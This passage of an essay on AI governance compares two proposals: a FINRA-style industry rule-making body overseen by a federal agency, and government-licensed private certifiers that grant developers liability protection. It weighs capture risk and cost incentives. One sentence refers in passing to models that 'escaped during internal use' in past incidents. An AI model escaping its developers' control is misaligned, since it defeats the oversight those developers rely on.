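Thomas would copy the arrangement that governs American stockbrokers. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) writes and enforces rules for more than 3,000 firms, which must be members to trade. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, approves the rules and can change them. Because Congress set up this system, FINRA can coordinate competitors without breaking antitrust law.

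For AI, Congress would create a supervising agency, which would recognize the Frontier Model Forum as the industry's rule-making body. Every developer above a certain size would have to join and pay fees. If a model scored too high on a test of biological risk, its developer would have to run more tests before release. A developer that released the model without running them could be fined and have to withdraw it, and the agency could sue if the Forum did nothing. Small changes to the tests could take effect at once, so the rules could keep up with the technology better than a statute.

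The main danger is that the companies would run the body for their own benefit. Thomas mentions the "odd-eighths" scandal of 1994, in which dealers on the Nasdaq stock exchange avoided quoting certain prices, which kept their profit on each trade high. An AI body would have perhaps a dozen members, each with far more political influence than a typical stockbroker. Thomas replies that a dozen companies are easier to watch than 3,000, and that independent directors and protection for whistleblowers would help. That might work if the agency had enough experts of its own to judge which rules were reasonable. Otherwise it would depend on the companies' judgment.

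#### Certification in exchange for protection

Ball proposes that a government commission license several private bodies to certify AI developers. Each body would write its own safety and security standards and audit its members once a year. People harmed by someone's misuse of a certified developer's model could sue the developer only if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Developers would remain liable if a model escaped during internal use, as in the summer's incidents.

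Competing certifiers might attract developers by being lenient. To prevent this, the commission could revoke a negligent certifier's license, which would end the protection of every company it had certified. A careful developer would then have reason to avoid a certifier with careless clients. But if one certifier covered most of the leading developers, the commission might hesitate to revoke its license over one company's failure, since that would expose all of them to lawsuits.

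Since joining would be voluntary, developers would accept the standard only if it cost them no more than the protection was worth. Suppose lawsuits over misuse cost a company $200 million a year on average, and certification would remove that cost. The company might spend $50 million on better tests and audits, but it would turn down a standard that required a delay costing $1 billion. Private certification could therefore improve everyday safety practices, but developers would be unlikely to accept a major slowdown to get certified.
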